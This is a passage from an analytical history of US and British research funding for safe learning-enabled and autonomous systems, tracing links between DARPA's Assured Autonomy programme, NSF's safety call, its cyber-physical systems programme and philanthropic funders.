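At least one investigator in the second round had close ties to DARPA. Claire Tomlin of Berkeley spoke at the 2025 meeting about a project that is not among the first 11. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (2025) credits DARPA's Assured Autonomy and ANSR programmes with supporting Tomlin's work. Of the 21 investigators who gave short talks that day, Tomlin and Matni have documented ties to DARPA, and Tran and Xiang probably have ties too.

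Some links come from training rather than contracts. Jaime Fernández Fisac, who heads a robot safety laboratory at Princeton, earned a doctorate at Berkeley in 2019 and co-wrote *FaSTrack* (2021) with Tomlin. Fisac attended the NSF meeting, but it is not certain that Fisac holds Princeton's award.

By contrast, none of the seven theory-team leaders named in the section on ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme wrote any of these DARPA-funded papers.

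### An idea that moved with its authors

The Pennsylvania–Berkeley grant matters here because it funded the same people to continue working on the same subject. *Bridging Offline Design and Online Adaptation in Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (Matni, Pappas and Recht, 2025) compares three ways to design a controller for a machine whose behaviour has been estimated from limited data. Engineers can trust the estimate (certainty equivalence), prepare for the worst case that fits the data (robust control), or choose what works best on average across all the plausible cases (domain randomisation).

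Suppose that a drone's motors may be weaker or stronger than the estimate, and that three possible controllers have these costs, where lower is better:

| Controller | Weak motors | Motors as estimated | Strong motors | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 50 | 2 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Medium | 9 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Firm | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Certainty equivalence picks the gentle controller, which does badly if the motors are weak. Robust control picks the firm one, which has the mildest worst case but incurs a penalty of 8 whatever happens. Domain randomisation picks the medium one. Matni and colleagues present domain randomisation as nearly matching the strengths of both other methods, since it is reliable when data are scarce but avoids the excess caution of robust control. Their theoretical result covers only simple linear systems.

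DARPA had helped pay for work on the first two methods. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* covered one of them, and *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (2020), by Dean and Recht, covered the other. The NSF project therefore continued a line of research that Assured Autonomy had supported. But the Navy had also supported both papers, Siemens and Amazon had supported one, and NSF had supported the other. The overlap is therefore as much evidence of the Navy's influence on NSF as of DARPA's.

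### Officials and federal plans

NSF lists four programme directors from three computing divisions as contacts for the 2023 call: Jie Yang, Anindya Banerjee, David Corman and Pavithra Prabhakar. The list gives their posts but not their earlier careers, so it does not show whether any of them had worked in defence research. A former defence researcher in that role would have had less freedom than a DARPA manager, because three colleagues shared the call and outside experts reviewed the proposals.

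NSF and DARPA staff did meet in government working groups. Michael Littman, whose NSF division took part in the call, helped write the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023). The plan's writing team included someone from the Missile Defense Agency but nobody from DARPA. Littman and DARPA's Neil Gerr both worked on the council's *2020–2024 Progress Report* (2024), but it came out in July 2024, after both of the call's deadlines.

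Kathleen Fisher, who went from HACMS to ARIA, is the clearest case of an official who moved from a DARPA programme to a civilian funder. ARIA turned to verified software before Fisher became chief executive, so Fisher may have encouraged the change but cannot have started it. By contrast, Geoffrey Irving of Britain's AI Security Institute came from the AI industry.

Federal research plans published after 2017 show little sign that Assured Autonomy changed how the government as a whole thought about AI safety. The 2023 plan reuses text from the 2016 and 2019 plans and keeps all eight strategies from 2019. Its safety strategy calls for research on testing, validating and verifying AI systems and on protecting them from attack, a description broad enough to cover work in almost any discipline. The 2024 progress report remarks on the "noteworthy continuity" of federal strategy across administrations.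 It also lists 11 of 21 federal bodies as working on safety and security, including DARPA, NSF and NASA, so NSF could have learned about the subject from many bodies besides DARPA.

Ideas may also have moved by a more specific route, a series of workshops that began in October 2019 and brought together people from universities, companies and government. *Assured Autonomy: Path Toward Living With Autonomous Systems We Can Trust* (2020) reports on these workshops, and its title begins with the name of DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme. Its recommendations were meant to help agencies design research programmes. NSF officials could easily have used the report, but a citation or a shared author would be needed to show that they did.

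### The history of "learning-enabled"

The phrase "learning-enabled" in the name of NSF's programme is better evidence of DARPA's influence than most shared terms, because researchers had other ways of saying the same thing. *Verisig*, for example, cites a 2017 conference paper by Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia on cyber-physical systems "with machine learning components". The earliest use of "learning-enabled" found for this history is also from 2017, in DARPA's material for Assured Autonomy. Neema's goal for that programme was to assure "Learning-Enabled, Cyber Physical Systems", which DARPA shortened to LE-CPS.

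Researchers soon adopted it. By October 2018 the *Verification for Machine Learning, Autonomy, and Neural Networks Survey* (2018) could cite a paper on the safety of "Learning-Enabled Components", and Vanderbilt University defined the same term in describing its DARPA project. The phrase then spread to research that NSF paid for:

- CPS-VO's *Safe Learning-Enabled Cyberphysical Systems* describes the Northeastern University project of about 2020.
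- *Safety-Assured Design and Adaptation of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* is a conference paper that lists four NSF awards.
- CPS-VO's *Formal Methods for Safe, Efficient, and Transferable Learning-enabled Autonomy* describes a Washington University project that started in April 2023. Its number suggests an application in 2022, before NSF published the safety call.

The sequence is consistent with DARPA making the phrase popular and NSF picking it up, probably from its own grant holders, though an earlier use could still turn up. NSF also gave the phrase a broader meaning. DARPA applied it to machines such as vehicles, but NSF defined a learning-enabled system as any system with "embedded machine-learning components", which would include a chatbot. The phrase is therefore fairly good evidence that DARPA influenced how NSF described the problem, but much weaker evidence that it influenced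 which disciplines NSF chose to fund, because the broader definition let in researchers whom Assured Autonomy would not have needed.

### NSF's own cyber-physical systems programme

NSF had been funding research through its cyber-physical systems programme for years, so it may not have needed DARPA's example. The programme's investigators held their twelfth annual meeting in November 2022, so the first was in about 2011, before HACMS began. CPS-VO's *Intelligent Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022), the slides from one session, included the question of what science would speed up the certification of "AI-enabled mission-critical systems". NSF published its safety call less than four months later.

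The researchers whom DARPA funded often had NSF money too, in some cases before 2017, as would be expected if this programme was the real source. Seven of the papers by researchers in Assured Autonomy, counting Bastani's probable case, list their funders, and five list NSF among them. *Reach-SDP* and *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* name the cyber-physical systems programme. *SOTER* (2018), on runtime assurance for robots, lists an NSF grant whose number indicates a 2015 application, two years before DARPA announced Assured Autonomy.

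If this explanation is right, there should also be winners with a background in cyber-physical systems but no DARPA contract. Kyriakos Vamvoudakis of Georgia Tech, who won a grant in the second round, seems to be one, since his biography on CPS-VO lists no DARPA programme. But civilian and military funding are hard to separate even in his case, because the biography lists an NSF early-career award from 2018 alongside an Army young investigator award from 2019 and a Defense Department social-science award.

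The two explanations overlap, since many people at the 2022 meeting would have known DARPA's work, and some had probably done it. The older programme better explains why NSF's reviewers and applicants already knew each other's methods. It does less to explain the phrase "learning-enabled", which NSF's grant holders seem to have adopted only after DARPA did.

### Methods older than either programme

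The methods go back further. *Verisig* applies the theory of hybrid systems to neural networks. These systems combine smooth change with sudden switches, as when a thermostat turns a heater on and off. Alur and colleagues published an analysis of such systems in 1995, and Pappas also worked on them in the 1990s.

Many networks are built from sigmoid units, which turn an input x into σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). *Verisig* treats this calculation as if it were motion. Let g(t) = σ(tx), with t running from 0 to 1. Then g starts at 1/2, ends at the unit's output σ(x), and obeys the equation

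g′ = x · g · (1 − g).

Engineers already used this kind of equation for moving machines. Flow*, a tool published in 2013 to calculate where a hybrid system could go, can therefore also calculate what a network could output, and follow the network and the machine together. In one test, the researchers proved that a simulated quadcopter would stay within 0.32 metres of its planned path over 30 steps, starting from any of 16 neighbouring regions. Each proof took between 11 and 59 minutes, for a network with only two hidden layers of 20 units.

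DARPA paid researchers who already had this expertise to apply it to learned components, and NSF later did the same. It is hard to say whether these researchers would have moved in that direction without DARPA, but neural networks were becoming common enough by 2017 that somebody in the field would surely have tried.

### Certification and civil engineering

Aviation is another possible common source, since regulators had demanded evidence of safety long before DARPA funded autonomy research. If NSF had followed aviation, its call should have included specific certification practices, such as traceable requirements or compliance with a standard. NSF asked for rigorous evidence but let applicants choose the method. According to GovCIO Media's *NSF Funded 500 New AI Programs in 2023 With More to Come*, the programme aimed to bring to software a culture of safety already common in civil engineering.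 This supports a source in engineering, but not aviation in particular.

The investigators looked to several industries. *Science of Safe AI*, the report on the 2025 workshop, lists six efforts to set safety standards. Two concern aviation, and the others cover driverless cars, medical devices, general functional safety and AI risk management. Certification can explain why NSF wanted evidence, but not why so many of the grant winners worked on control and verification.

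### The British programmes on autonomy

Britain had its own civilian research on autonomous machines, including the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme and the Assuring Autonomy International Programme at York. *Sense-Assess-eXplain (SAX)* (2020) came out of the York programme. Its researchers wanted to build trust in driverless cars in difficult conditions by using sensors that work in bad weather and poor light and by explaining what the car was doing.

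If these programmes were the source of Britain's AI safety funding, ARIA and the AI Security Institute should have favoured safety cases, sensing and explanation. The prediction holds only for the institute, whose alignment team writes sketches of safety cases. Even then, the institute could have taken the idea from British industry, which had used safety cases for decades. ARIA's first programme director preferred certificates and category theory, and cited DARPA's HACMS programme as a precedent. Defence research therefore explains ARIA's choices better than the British programmes do.

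Defence problems have also entered the general literature on autonomy. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) uses Assured Autonomy's underwater vehicle as a case study, alongside a US government contest in which robots assemble and move goods in a simulated warehouse. Researchers can now learn from DARPA's test problem without having held a DARPA contract, and a search of acknowledgements would not detect this influence.

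### Funding whoever applies

NSF could only choose among the proposals it received. Perhaps it funded control engineers because they had proposals ready, and would have funded other researchers if those researchers had applied.

The research communities started from different ideas of the problem. *Science of Safe AI* explains that machine-learning researchers often equate safety with robustness, where a small change to the input should not change the answer. Control engineers think of safety as a machine never leaving a set of safe states once it is inside, which is the property a barrier certificate proves. NSF's call suited the control engineers' idea better.

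This explanation predicts something that the defence explanation does not. As other fields became interested in safety, the same call should have attracted different proposals. The agenda of the 2025 meeting allows a rough check. Ten of the 21 short talks came from projects that are not in the first round, by their titles and universities, and so presumably from the second. At least three were about neither robots nor control:

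- Han Zhao spoke about editing models to locate and change the information they store.
- Hanghang Tong spoke about graph neural networks, which learn from networks of connections.
- Xueru Zhang spoke about the long-term safety of people and AI systems that influence each other.

In the first round, all but a few projects were about machines or about choosing actions, so the range of topics seems to have widened although the call stayed the same. The numbers are small, and a talk's title may not describe the whole project. Still, Tomlin is the only one of the ten speakers with a documented link to Assured Autonomy, which is also consistent with a funder drawing on whichever fields applied.

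Some winning teams brought together people with different backgrounds, even when formal methods were central to the project. Alur's project at Pennsylvania will train a robot to do kitchen tasks such as cooking pasta. Users will write the rules in a logical language and show the robot pictures of what each term means, such as spilling water. Dinesh Jayaraman, a robotics researcher on the team, told Mallon that the team won partly because its four members "came from slightly different viewpoints". Bastani is the only member with a link to Assured Autonomy, and that link is probable, not confirmed.

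### Following a philanthropic partner

One comparison suggests that NSF did not follow the tastes of its partner Open Philanthropy when choosing awards. Good Ventures' *Harvard University — AI Interpretability, Controllability, and Safety Research* describes a $1 million grant that Open Philanthropy made by itself in January 2024. The grant paid Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas to study whether language models form internal pictures of their users and of themselves. None of NSF's first 11 project summaries describes anything similar, although NSF had announced an award to Harvard only weeks before that grant.

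The comparison does not rule out Open Philanthropy's influence. It gave NSF its $5 million specifically for research on guarantees, so it may have wanted NSF to fund what its own grants did not. Its influence would also explain the alignment passages in the call better than DARPA's programme or the older research on cyber-physical systems would.

Private funders of AI safety did not generally prefer formal proof. Schmidt Sciences' *SAFE AI Research Agenda* (2024) put formal verification out of scope "for now". It asked whether statistics, theoretical computer science or the science of measurement could give a numerical level of confidence in an AI system. It said existing guarantees covered only simple properties. If the NSF had modelled its programme on the philanthropies', it would probably have included fewer control engineers.
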